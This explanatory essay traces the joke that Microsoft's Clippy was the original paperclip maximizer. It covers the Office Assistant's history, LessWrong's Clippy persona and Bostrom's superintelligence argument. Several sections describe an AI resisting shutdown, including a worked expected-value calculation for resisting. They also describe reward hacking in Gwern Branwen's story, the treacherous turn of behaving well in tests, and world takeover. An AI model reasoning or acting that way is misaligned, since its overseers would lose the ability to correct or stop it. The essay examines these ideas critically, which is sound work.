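# The joke that Microsoft's Clippy was the original paperclip maximizer

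## What are the two paperclips in the joke?

Clippy was the animated paperclip that offered help to users of Microsoft Office in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a machine turning the whole Earth into paperclip factories. According to a long-running joke, Clippy was the original paperclip maximizer.

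### The Office Assistant

Clippy's official name was Clippit. It was the default character for the Office Assistant, a help feature, and users could replace it with a dog, a cat or a smiling dot. Steven Sinofsky, a longtime Microsoft executive who worked on Office 97, explains where the idea came from in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online memoir, *Hardcore Software*. Office had become so large that customers requested features it already had. In most workplaces, one colleague had mastered the software and everyone else went to that person for help. Sinofsky's team called this colleague the guru and set out to build a guru into Office.

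Microsoft gave Clippy a face because of work by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two Stanford researchers who found that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people. Microsoft had already tried the idea in Microsoft Bob, a suite of home software launched in January 1995 and set in a cartoon house with a puppy as guide. Bob did badly. The Office team concluded that an entire cartoon world would not work and settled for one figure in a small window.

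The figure delivered routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file. Users could also click on it and type a question in ordinary words. Someone who asked how to print sideways, for example, would learn about the landscape setting. A click could also bring up suggestions based on the user's latest commands. In Microsoft's 2005 blog post *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky gives the example of a user who chooses Print, cancels, and chooses Print again. The Assistant would then suggest help with printing.

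People remember Clippy for offering help they had not requested. When a Word user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, perhaps below an address, and pressed return, the paperclip appeared with the words "It looks like you're writing a letter" and an offer of help. Accepting the offer opened a wizard, a series of dialog boxes that Sinofsky describes as incredibly complicated and full of options that mostly went unused. Users who declined could expect the same offer with their next letter.

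SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* notes that Office 97 came out in November 1996 but was named for the following year. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP, due on 31 May 2001, would have the Assistant turned off by default, and used the change as a selling point. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001), Microsoft product manager Lisa Gurry conceded that users could switch the character off in any version of Office. Asked about the market research behind the campaign, Gurry called it mostly anecdotal and cited a sketch on Conan O'Brien's television show in which somebody shot Clippy. Office 2003 was the last version to include the Assistant, which Microsoft removed from Office 2007.

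### How the Assistant made its guesses

Accounts of Clippy often say it used Bayesian artificial intelligence, which is true of part of it. That part was based on research from the Lumière project, which Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), which dates from 1998 but was posted online in 2013, describes the prototype and what became of it.

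A Bayesian model starts with an estimate of how likely each possible need is and revises the estimates as evidence arrives. A need becomes more likely when the observed signs are common among people who have it and rare among people who don't. Users who would welcome help tend to pause suddenly while typing, but so do users distracted by something outside the task, so a pause alone is weak evidence. A pause after a search through several menus is stronger evidence. The Lumière researchers also made evidence lose weight as the user took further actions, by letting experts assign an observation a "likelihood half-life" counted in those actions.

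Their prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel covered about 40 problems that a user might have, and recognized about 600 terms in typed questions. It turned mouse and keyboard events into patterns with names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering", and used these to compute the probability of each need the user might have and the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. The prototype opened a small window with advice only when the second probability passed a threshold set by the user. Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the work, describes a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The window did not interrupt typing, and if the user ignored it, it disappeared with a brief apology.

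The caution was based on experiment. Before building the models, the researchers had people work through Excel tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice, which the subjects believed came from an experimental help system. Even human experts found it hard to tell what a user was trying to do. When they guessed wrong, subjects took the advice seriously, stopped what they were doing and began trying out whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert then concluded that the guess had been right and sent more of the same advice. With practice, the experts gave less advice and hedged it with an "if".

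Much of this was left out of Office 97. The shipped Assistant covered far more ground than the prototype, with up to thousands of possible user goals in each program, but Horvitz and colleagues call its models shallower. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate the user's competence. It considered only a few simple actions, and only the most recent ones, and when the user typed a question it ignored what the user had just been doing. The largest omission was in how it handled interruptions, because Office 97 did not use the prototype's calculation of whether a person wanted help and showed the results of the Bayesian inference only to users who requested them.

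So the Bayesian part of Clippy never interrupted anybody. According to Horvitz, the interruptions came from a "relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team placed on top to bring the character forward with tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract people and hoped that later versions would use their method instead. The letter offer fits this description well, since the same cue always triggered the same offer, however the user had responded to it before.

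Sinofsky instead says that deciding when to step in was the hardest part of the feature, and that the artificial intelligence of the day was not up to it because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. Sinofsky was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian work later told *The Economist* that Microsoft had used too little of the technology, since it was "as much their work as our work." The 1998 paper is the better source on what shipped, because it is specific and the researchers wrote it while they were still working with the Office division and had little reason to embarrass it. Office 97 never tested whether the full Lumière system would have annoyed people less. Human experts had trouble in the researchers' own study, which is some reason to doubt that it would have.

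### Why people disliked it

Luke Swartz, a Stanford undergraduate in the class of 2003, wrote a senior thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, to find out whether Clippy's concept or its execution was at fault. The thesis combined a theoretical discussion with interviews of Word users and an experiment that compared different on-screen agents. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that Swartz found both at fault and called the character "almost a textbook case of what not to do" in designing such an agent. An agent should leave users feeling in control of the program and follow human rules of etiquette. Clippy did neither, and Swartz singled out its unprompted offer to help write a letter as its main fault.

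In the experiment, users' reactions to an agent depended on how it was labeled, both by the software and by the users themselves. Reactions also depended on whether the agent appeared as a character and whether it behaved Politely or told jokes, and these effects interacted with the labels. The interviews also revealed confusion about the Assistant. In passages that Nova (2009) quotes in *About why people hate Clippy*, Swartz notes that beginners, the people the Assistant was for, were unsure what it was supposed to do. Experienced users blamed it for things that Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. Some of the hatred of Clippy was therefore hatred of Word, and users directed it at the paperclip because it was the only part of the program with a face.

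Nass, whose research had helped to inspire the character, came to a similar view of its manners. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable* (2010), Nass writes that Clippy was abysmal as a social partner. It kept offering to help with letters even after repeated refusals, gave the same unhelpful answer to a rephrased question, and never learned anyone's name or preferences. In 1998, Microsoft asked Nass for evidence that the design could improve. Nass responded with a version that asked whether its advice had helped. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry and opened an e-mail of complaint to Microsoft, urging the user to be tougher. All 25 people who tried it loved it. The demonstration was small and run by the designer of the change, but the underlying help system was the same as before, so the result supports Swartz's finding that behavior mattered a good deal. Microsoft did not pursue the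 idea.

Sinofsky, who worked at Microsoft, agrees about the letter. Of all the team's decisions, he thinks having the Assistant appear when a user typed "Dear" was "really the mistake". The team had thought it harmless because Word already showed a tip about letters in a yellow bar at the top of the screen. Bill Gates had mocked the idea of an animated helper from the start. In meetings he called it "the clown" and acted out a user clicking "next" over and over until the user only wanted the clown to go away. The programmers named the feature TFC in their code after Gates's nickname, and the title of Sinofsky's chapter spells out the abbreviation.

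Yet people in early focus groups mostly liked the Assistant. The open hostility came from technically skilled users, many of whom wanted to turn it off at once, though some allowed that it might suit others. Sinofsky concludes that such users are gatekeepers, whose dislike can make a feature fail even when it was never meant for them. In a comment on the *Hardcore Software* chapter, a former colleague describes visiting an investment bank in San Francisco, where the chief information officer was irate about Clippy because it used computing resources and he saw no use for it. The support staff in the cubicles outside all had the Assistant running, with the cat, the dolphin or the robot in place of the paperclip, and said that it made their computers friendlier. Press reviews were overwhelmingly bad, but in 2005 Microsoft was still getting letters from people who loved "the little guy".

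### Bostrom's two passages

The other paperclip has no face and takes up very little of the text that made it well known, a short paper by Bostrom on the ethical questions that superintelligence would raise. Bostrom calls the paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas." He defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from original scientific work to good judgment and dealing with people. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do what no single person can, but they do not qualify either because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

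Paperclips first come up in Bostrom's list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence might have the supreme goal of serving humanity, or some particular person, and feel no wish to rebel. It might also have "something completely arbitrary" as its sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would then "resist with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom does not say how the machine came to have the goal. He uses paperclips because nobody would expect a great mind to care about them, and another trivial object would have worked as well.

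The paperclip example returns near the end of the paper, in a discussion of whether people should hurry or delay the development of superintelligence. Bostrom has already argued that the builders should give the machine a philanthropic top goal, and he now lists ways they might fail to. They might choose to have it serve only themselves. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", which could produce a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The same kind of mistake could have a subtler result, a false utopia that looks good to people now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom ends the paragraph by warning that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it."

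In the paper, Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as the military use of advanced nanotechnology. The overall risk therefore seems lowest to him if people build one as soon as possible and with great care.

Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips in two sentences, which total about eighty words. It does not use the phrase "paperclip maximizer" or mention Microsoft or its Office Assistant.

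## How did Clippy become a name for the paperclip maximizer?

The joke that joins the two paperclips, like other Clippy parodies, keeps the wording of Clippy's offer, "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?", but changes what the user is doing. A screenshot in Know Your Meme's *Clippy* shows that the user could get help with the letter, type it without help, or never see the tip again. One reader of the entry had Clippy notice that somebody was writing a comment, then offer to check the spelling, write a different comment or smash the computer with a hammer.

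In the version about artificial intelligence, the user is taking over the world or turning the universe into paperclips. Most of the humor comes from Clippy keeping its usual manner and offering to help with the end of the world as if it were another office task. The joke doesn't need to explain why the catastrophe involves paperclips, because Clippy is a paperclip.

Few of the cartoons, captions and headlines that make this joke are dated, and it is unclear who first had Clippy offer to help turn the universe into paperclips. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, has separate entries for Clippy and for the thought experiment, *Paperclip Maximizer*, and neither mentions the other. The merger of the two is easier to trace in prose, much of it written by people who read the same website.

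### A nickname on LessWrong

That website is LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had already written about a paperclip maximizer in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that a LessWrong rerun dates to 3 September 2008. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In Yudkowsky's version, one player wants to save human lives and the other wants paperclips, so that readers would feel no sympathy for the second player. Some people who discussed the puzzle called that player Clippy.

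From about 2009 or 2010, a LessWrong user named Clippy posted in character as a paperclip maximizer. In *User:Clippy*, Clippy answered frequently asked questions in the same character, denying being a human or a joke. Clippy defined a paperclip as an "inwardly-thrice-bent metal wire" that could hold several standard sheets of paper together at an edge without damaging them. The definition excluded anything too small or weak for the job. Without that minimum standard, a maximizer could divide the same lump of metal into infinitely many paperclips.

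Clippy claimed that it was far more intelligent than humans because it devoted more of its resources to making paperclips. But it was not intelligent enough to "FOOM", LessWrong's word for an AI improving itself at explosive speed. That explained why it was advertising for a job, through a humanoid robot that looked like a stocky man, instead of dismantling the planet.

According to the FAQ, a paperclip maximizer was a "clippy", without a capital letter, and the plural was "clippys". Only the account itself was "Clippy", so the lowercase word no longer named a particular character, from Microsoft or anywhere else. In *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, the same user proposes "staply" for a staple maximizer, and another user, wedrifid, objects to the missing capitals.

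Much of the comedy came from applying one goal to everything. When somebody asked what stopped Clippy from murdering a person it disliked, the answer was that the person might still be useful for making paperclips. People who bought paperclips counted as good humans. Another user, Kevin, promised Clippy 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms of paperclips in fifty years in exchange for $50,000 now. Kevin wrote that Clippy had paid $1,000 so far, with the money actually going to Yudkowsky's research organization, the Singularity Institute.

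Some comments made a technical point in the same voice. One was about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the signal that measures its success so that the signal always reads high. Clippy argued that a clippy would not do this, because it wants paperclips to exist and faking the reading on a paperclip counter doesn't create any.

Opinion of the account was mixed. One user called it one of the site's best-loved celebrities, while another worried that novelty accounts would drown out real discussion. Wedrifid accused whoever ran it of posting dishonestly under several names and promised to vote down everything it wrote. An early reader wanted Clippy to drop the Microsoft material and keep to ethical subtleties and hints about scrap metal, so the account did play on the Office character at first.

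LessWrong's wiki went further than the FAQ, because on the old version of the site the address for "Clippy" opened its article on the thought experiment. The wiki had that article by April 2009, according to Know Your Meme. The article, *Paperclip maximizer*, recommended the account to readers, along with Clippius Maximus, a Facebook page of memes and remarks on current events from a clippy's point of view.

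### Clippy in fiction and philosophy

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen (2022), makes the fullest use of the merged character. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment and goes out for the night. The experiment breeds AI models, named HQU, that learn to earn reward on a huge range of tasks, from games to predicting text. Overnight, one of them forms the concept of being an agent in a world and works out that it is in training.

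HQU then reads part of an old web page, a dialogue with an evil AI named "Clippy". The page warns that a powerful AI might behave well for a time and then turn to some arbitrary goal, such as manufacturing paperclips. MoogleBook's censors had removed politically sensitive terms from the training data, but "paperclip" was apparently not on their list. To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to model how Clippy thinks. The description fits HQU's own circumstances so well that it considers whether it might be Clippy, and assigns this a probability of about 0.001%.

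Two calculations turn this passing thought into a plan. The first is expected value, the size of a payoff multiplied by its probability. HQU imagines Clippy seizing control of the computers that calculate its reward and setting the reward higher. That payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy outweighs everything else, so HQU's choices begin to shift toward what Clippy would do. The second is Bayesian updating, as in the Lumière project. Each time HQU notices itself acting like Clippy, it has more evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising, which shifts HQU's choices further toward Clippy's.

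At this point HQU imagines Clippy reviewing its record and saying, "It looks like you are trying to take over the world", with the usual offer of help. HQU is guessing what it is trying to do, as the Office Assistant did with users, so the AI is both the assistant and the user. From then on Branwen calls it Clippy.

This Clippy wants reward, not paperclips. It knows that humans would call its plan reward hacking or wireheading, but it "just doesn't care." The LessWrong account had insisted that a true paperclip maximizer would never be tempted by such a plan. By now the name no longer implied a connection to Microsoft or a goal of making paperclips, and could refer to any AI that turns on its makers.

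Philosophers use the name in serious work. In the 2021 essay *In search of benevolence (or: what should you get Clippy for Christmas?)*, Joe Carlsmith asked what it would mean to be altruistic toward a paperclip maximizer. A later essay, *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), uses the machine as an example of how not to treat others. Carlsmith uses "Clippy" to mean the AI in the thought experiment, which the essay credits to Yudkowsky. The Office character plays no part in the argument.

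Carlsmith begins by comparing a paperclip maximizer with a strict utilitarian. The maximizer would take people apart to make paperclips from their atoms, and a utilitarian with enough power might do so too, because the same atoms could be arranged to feel more pleasure than a human body does. If humans differ from Clippy only in preferring better things to fill the universe with, Carlsmith argues, they are still a danger to everyone else. An agent that is also nice, in Carlsmith's sense, gives other agents' wishes some weight for their own sake, even when those agents want something it finds pointless.

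Carlsmith tests this on an imaginary sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. By ordinary liberal standards, this is their business and no worse than collecting stamps. People often confuse the fear that an AI will kill and steal with the fear that its values will shape the future in place of human ones, and this case separates the two. Liberal societies have firm rules against killing and theft, but much weaker grounds for objecting to someone who acquires resources fairly and uses them for something dull. On this view, much of what makes Clippy frightening is its disregard for other people's boundaries rather than its interest in paperclips.

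A forum user has also applied the nickname retroactively to Bostrom's own work. In a post about his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the user recalls first encountering the "clippy apocalypse" there and credits Bostrom with inventing it.

### Paperclips with no Clippy

Some of the best-known uses of the thought experiment leave Clippy out. In October 2017, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the maximizer. The developer Omar Rizwan had made a game with the same premise earlier that year. *Universal Paperclips* opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". The player starts with 1,000 inches of wire and sells clips at 25 cents each, then buys machines called AutoClippers that make clips automatically.

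As the numbers grow, the player earns the trust of human supervisors, who allow the AI more computing power. According to Vice's essay on the game, the AI then trades stocks, buys out competitors and hypnotizes customers. Eventually it bribes the humans into handing over the planet, turns them and everything else on Earth into paperclips, and sends self-replicating probes into space. The display counts probes lost to "value drift", which are copies that no longer share the original's goal and that the player must fight.

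Lantz's game is funny in a different way from the Clippy caption, which lets readers laugh at an annoying helper. In the game, no character pops up to offer help. The player sees text, figures and buttons, and wants the figures to rise. This gives the player the maximizer's goal and shows how absorbing it is. *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation* (Warren, 2026) describes about six hours of "quiet acquisition" and finds the joke more powerful now than it was in 2017.

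A prank on OpenAI relied on the thought experiment in the same way. *Rival Prank* (Harikrishnan, 2023), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic, a competitor, sent thousands of paper clips to OpenAI's offices. The paper clips didn't need to look like Clippy for people who work on AI to understand the suggestion that OpenAI might be the company that builds the maximizer.

### What Clippy usually stands for

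Most people who joke about Clippy aren't thinking of the paperclip maximizer. Parodies began while the Assistant was still in Office, and Microsoft joined in. Its product managers staged Clippy's execution at a developers' conference in Denver, where the paperclip cried "I'm melting, I'm melting" and vanished. The webcomic *User Friendly* mocked the character in July 2000. For the launch of Office XP the following year, Microsoft hired the comedian Gilbert Gottfried to voice an unemployed Clippy and let the public vote on its next career. Wikipedia's *Office Assistant* also describes a video game from the campaign in which players used office supplies to kill an army of paperclips.

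Later jokes had less to do with the software. Mental Floss lists *Conquered by Clippy*, a 16-page erotic story that Leonard Delaney published in 2015, and a 2017 browser extension that let Clippy appear on almost any web page. *Saga Publishes Novel Co-Written by Clippy*, an April 2025 spoof in Locus, plays on the fear that AI writes bad prose. In it, the novelist Daryl Gregory takes on Clippy as a co-author, finds it a terrible writer and ends up writing every sentence alone.

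Nancy Baym of Microsoft Research and three co-authors studied the jokes more systematically in *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman et al., 2019). They searched for "Clippy" on Know Your Meme, Me.me, Tumblr, Instagram and Reddit and found 3,016 images. After they removed hair clips, other irrelevant pictures and images that used paperclips only as decoration, they had 1,148 memes, many of them copies. The paper gives the number of distinct images as 340 in one place and 354 in another.

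The researchers sorted these images into 14 overlapping categories. Some categories concerned Clippy's character, which could be snarky, mechanical or earnest, and some concerned the figures shown with it, such as newer digital assistants. Others covered what it offered to help with, including bodily functions, political concerns and "dark temptations". The rest covered people's views of Clippy as annoying, pitiful or omnipotent. No category was about artificial intelligence destroying the world.

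Baym and colleagues found that the humor in the memes depends on a contrast between kinds of intelligence. Clippy is often too good at one kind and hopeless at another, especially at dealing with people. It may know the user's most private thoughts and still interrupt clumsily. It is sharpest when it helps users express scorn for others or tempts them toward self-destruction. The researchers read the memes as criticism of assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and concluded that Clippy's failure to adapt also makes it endearing.

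The study is good evidence about Clippy jokes in general but weaker evidence about the paperclip maximizer. It gives no counts for its separate categories, and a caption about conquering the universe could have gone under "dark temptations" or "omnipotent". Its five sites also didn't include LessWrong or Facebook, where the merged joke had a following. Still, if that joke had been common on Reddit or Tumblr, a team looking for themes in more than 300 images would probably have given it a category.

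Since chatbots arrived in office software, people have mostly used Clippy to criticize them. In 2024 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells a competing product, compared Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to Clippy. *At least Clippy was cute*, a blog post about Copilot's bad reviews, makes the same comparison with some nostalgia. It repeats the technology writer David Linthicum's complaints that Copilot is intrusive, unhelpful and prone to making things up. People once made the first two complaints about Clippy.

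Clippy took on a kinder meaning in August 2025, when Louis Rossmann, a repair technician who campaigns for consumers' rights on YouTube, urged viewers to make it their profile picture as a protest against technology companies. Rossmann said Clippy had been a nuisance, but it was only meant to help and did not collect anyone's data. Two months later Microsoft gave Copilot an animated face called Mico, with a hidden feature that turned it into Clippy if users tapped it enough times.

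## What does the joke get wrong about Bostrom's argument?

Bostrom's 2003 paper hardly explains why such a clever machine would go on making paperclips, or why nobody would be able to stop it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied much of the missing reasoning, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* used it to argue that catastrophe could be the default outcome. In outline, the argument goes like this:

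1. A superintelligence could have more or less any final goal, including one as pointless as making paperclips. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Almost any final goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off or changing the goal. This is instrumental convergence.
3. A superintelligence would be able to do these things even if people tried to stop it.
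4. A superintelligence whose goal leaves out human welfare could therefore kill everyone without any malice.

Clippy fits none of the three premises.

### Why a clever machine might make paperclips

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This skill can serve any end, so he treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. The exceptions include very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and minds with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. A superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but his thesis only concerns what is possible and doesn't imply that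 anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximizer.

A reader who commented on Oxford University Press's interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014) called the paperclip example "nonsensical" because no superhuman intelligence would have that goal. The objection assumes that intelligence includes wisdom. Bostrom answers it in his paper with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning his week even if he is irrational. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but an AI could be very powerful without being rational in that sense.

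Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a more careful objection. The instruction to maximize paperclips leaves a lot undefined. Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips nobody could use because all the paper and all the people have been turned into more clips. If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less threatening. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out its goal for itself. Petersen argues that it would do this by making its goals and beliefs fit together, and that this kind of reasoning could lead it toward ethical goals. Petersen acknowledges that coherence alone may not be enough, since a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wanted to maximize suffering seems possible. The objection is therefore more about how likely a paperclip maximizer is than about whether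 one could exist.

Another dispute is whether the case for AI catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence", as Müller and Cannon argued in 2021. The orthogonality thesis needs only skill at finding means, but an AI that could take over the world would presumably have general intelligence, which might include the ability to question its own goals. Häggström (2021) defends the case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Bostrom gives a reason to side with Häggström in Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*. An AI that considered changing its goal would have to judge the change by the goal it had at the time. A paperclip maximizer would foresee that a future self with better values would make fewer paperclips, and would count that as a loss.

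### Why it would resist a shutdown

The second premise, that some means are useful for almost any end, explains why a pointless goal could be dangerous. Bostrom's 2012 paper discusses five such means. An agent that survives can keep working toward its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because a future self with a different goal would work toward that instead. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would usually help too. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goal to win the trust of partners who could inspect it, and one with equally powerful rivals might find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

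An invented example illustrates the reasoning about survival. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer will make 1 billion paperclips if it keeps running and 1 million if people shut it down, and that the chance of a shutdown is 50%. If it does nothing to prevent the shutdown, it can expect 0.5 × 1 million + 0.5 × 1 billion paperclips, or 500.5 million. If it prevents the shutdown and makes 10 million fewer paperclips as a result, it still makes 990 million, so it prevents the shutdown. Fear and anger play no part in this calculation, and the result would be the same if the goal were to make postage stamps.

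With those numbers, resisting yields more paperclips than doing nothing whenever the chance of a shutdown is above about 1%, but only if resistance always works. If a failed attempt would leave the machine with only 1 million paperclips, it would need about a 51% chance of success to make resisting the better choice. A weak maximizer would therefore leave the off switch alone, even if it had the same goal as a strong one that would resist. The machine would also have no reason to resist if its replacement would make a billion paperclips anyway. Bostrom makes this point in an excerpt from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, where an AI is indifferent to its own end because it expects a successor with a similar goal.

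The psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes Pinker's objection that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is close to his orthogonality thesis. His reasoning about shutdown requires only that a machine have a goal that a shutdown would interfere with, not that it want to dominate anyone.

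### The factory and the million paperclips

The AI in *Superintelligence* manages production in a factory. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. In this version somebody clearly has a use for paperclips, which the 2003 paper never mentions. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, because the AI builds a vast apparatus to serve a modest-sounding goal.

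Bostrom doubts that asking for a million paperclips and no more would solve the problem, because an AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, or its sensors might be faulty. If it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a billion, has no other goals, and loses nothing by continuing, a recount that halves this chance is better than stopping. If the goal is *at least* a million, it can also make some spare paperclips to be safe. A footnote in the 2012 paper describes an AI whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips, which tests them again and again and acquires more resources for the tests.

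Programmers could instead tell the AI to stop when it is 95% sure. The philosopher John Danaher discussed this idea in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He reports Bostrom's answer, that the AI might reach 95% by a method humans wouldn't find sensible, and says he doesn't know "what to make of all this."

Bostrom's case is weaker for an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips than for one whose goal is to make as many as possible. The first AI would recount its paperclips endlessly only if it had nothing better to do and its goal didn't penalize the side effects, and Bostrom mentions such penalties as a possible exception. Grace adds in her notes that short time horizons should make huge investments less attractive. For example, an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips by Friday gains nothing from recounting them on Saturday.

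The danger would be much smaller if people could simply stop the machine, so *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes a separate premise, "Superpower", that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control, including humans. In the interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom says that such an agent would presumably expect people to reach for the off switch and would take precautions against it. He asks whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off switch on the back of the neck. The comparison is persuasive if the gap in ability between an AI and humans is as large as the one between humans and other apes. The theses about goals don't show whether an AI could open up such a gap before anyone noticed.

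### How Clippy compares

Clippy was a paperclip, but it had no goal of making any. The joke depends on confusing a character's appearance with its goal. A paperclip maximizer could look like anything, or have no visible form, and a maximizer based on Clippy's behavior would produce offers to help with letters instead of paperclips. Clippy also had no final goal in Bostrom's sense, because it interrupted users according to simple rules and did not search for the best way to achieve something.

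Clippy came closest to being single-minded when it kept repeating offers that the user had refused, but a maximizer would notice that this approach was failing and try another.

Clippy didn't resist a shutdown either. Users could turn it off, and Microsoft eventually removed it. The only resistance came from people who liked Clippy and wrote to Microsoft. The maximizer in the shutdown example gives up 10 million paperclips to avoid being shut down, because it can compare the future in which it keeps running with the one in which it doesn't, a comparison Clippy never made.

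The joke differs most from Bostrom's argument on competence. Clippy was a nuisance because it was bad at its job, whereas Bostrom's AI is dangerous because it is extremely good at its job. Grace's notes point out that catastrophes of this kind suppose "a great deal of success" in building AI, and compare two mistakes with a GPS. If you enter the wrong address, the GPS will guide you there quite well, but if you connect its internal wires wrongly, it will probably just not work. Clippy was more like the miswired GPS, and the maximizer is like the one with the wrong address.

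People who remember Clippy might reasonably conclude, as the Lumière researchers did, that a digital helper needs to be smarter. Bostrom warns against extending this conclusion to much more capable machines, writing that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In the excerpt from his book, driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then researchers release a far more capable system that has behaved well in every test, and it turns on them.

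He calls this the treacherous turn. It could happen, for example, if an AI cooperates while it is too weak to get away with anything else, like the maximizer with less than a 51% chance of success. As Danaher notes, the idea makes evidence of safety very hard to obtain, because a dangerous AI would behave well in tests too. Clippy's faults were visible to its testers and to anyone else who typed "Dear" and pressed return.

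The joke also gives the machine a face, while Bostrom's 2012 paper opens by warning against crediting machines with human motives. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom argues that an AI could be even less like us than an alien, which would have evolved and so might care about food, injury or offspring.

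Chen (2014) writes in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the paperclip maximizer to expose mistakes such as imagining a superintelligence as a very clever math nerd. The joke makes the machine familiar again by giving it eyes and a catchphrase.

A superintelligence might well be charming if charm were useful to it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and shows "a delightful personality" until it works out that it could achieve the goal more reliably by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The cartoon Clippy that cheerfully offers to help destroy the world is therefore less absurd than it seems, because an AI's friendly manner would not be evidence that its goal was friendly.

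### Why paperclips?

Clippy was the "original" paperclip maximizer only in the sense that it came first. It was still part of Office when Bostrom's paper appeared, so he could easily have seen it, as could anyone who used a computer at work. But the overlap in dates is no evidence that Clippy inspired his example.

Bostrom's remarks mostly explain why the choice of goal doesn't matter. He presented the goal as arbitrary in his 2003 paper and listed it beside counting sand grains and calculating pi in his 2012 paper. He told Ford that the paperclips are "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures" and that almost any other goal would do. This explains why he chose something trivial, but not why he chose paperclips over thumbtacks. According to the LessWrong Wiki, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they arouse little emotion. None of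 these explanations refers to Office. Paperclips were common on desks long before Microsoft or Bostrom used them, so each could have chosen them independently.

### Where the joke has a point

The best case for the joke rests on how Clippy behaved, not on the paperclip. Its designers meant well, but it acted on a wrong guess about what people wanted. They took the word "Dear" at the top of a document as a sign that the user wanted help with a letter. The rule worked as designed and annoyed the people it was meant to help.

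Bostrom worries about a similar problem he calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves the goal its programmers gave it, but in a way they didn't foresee and wouldn't have wanted. If the goal is to make people smile, it might paralyze their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out interference with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Smiling usually goes with happiness, just as "Dear" usually goes with a letter, and in both cases the designers use the sign as a substitute for what they care about.

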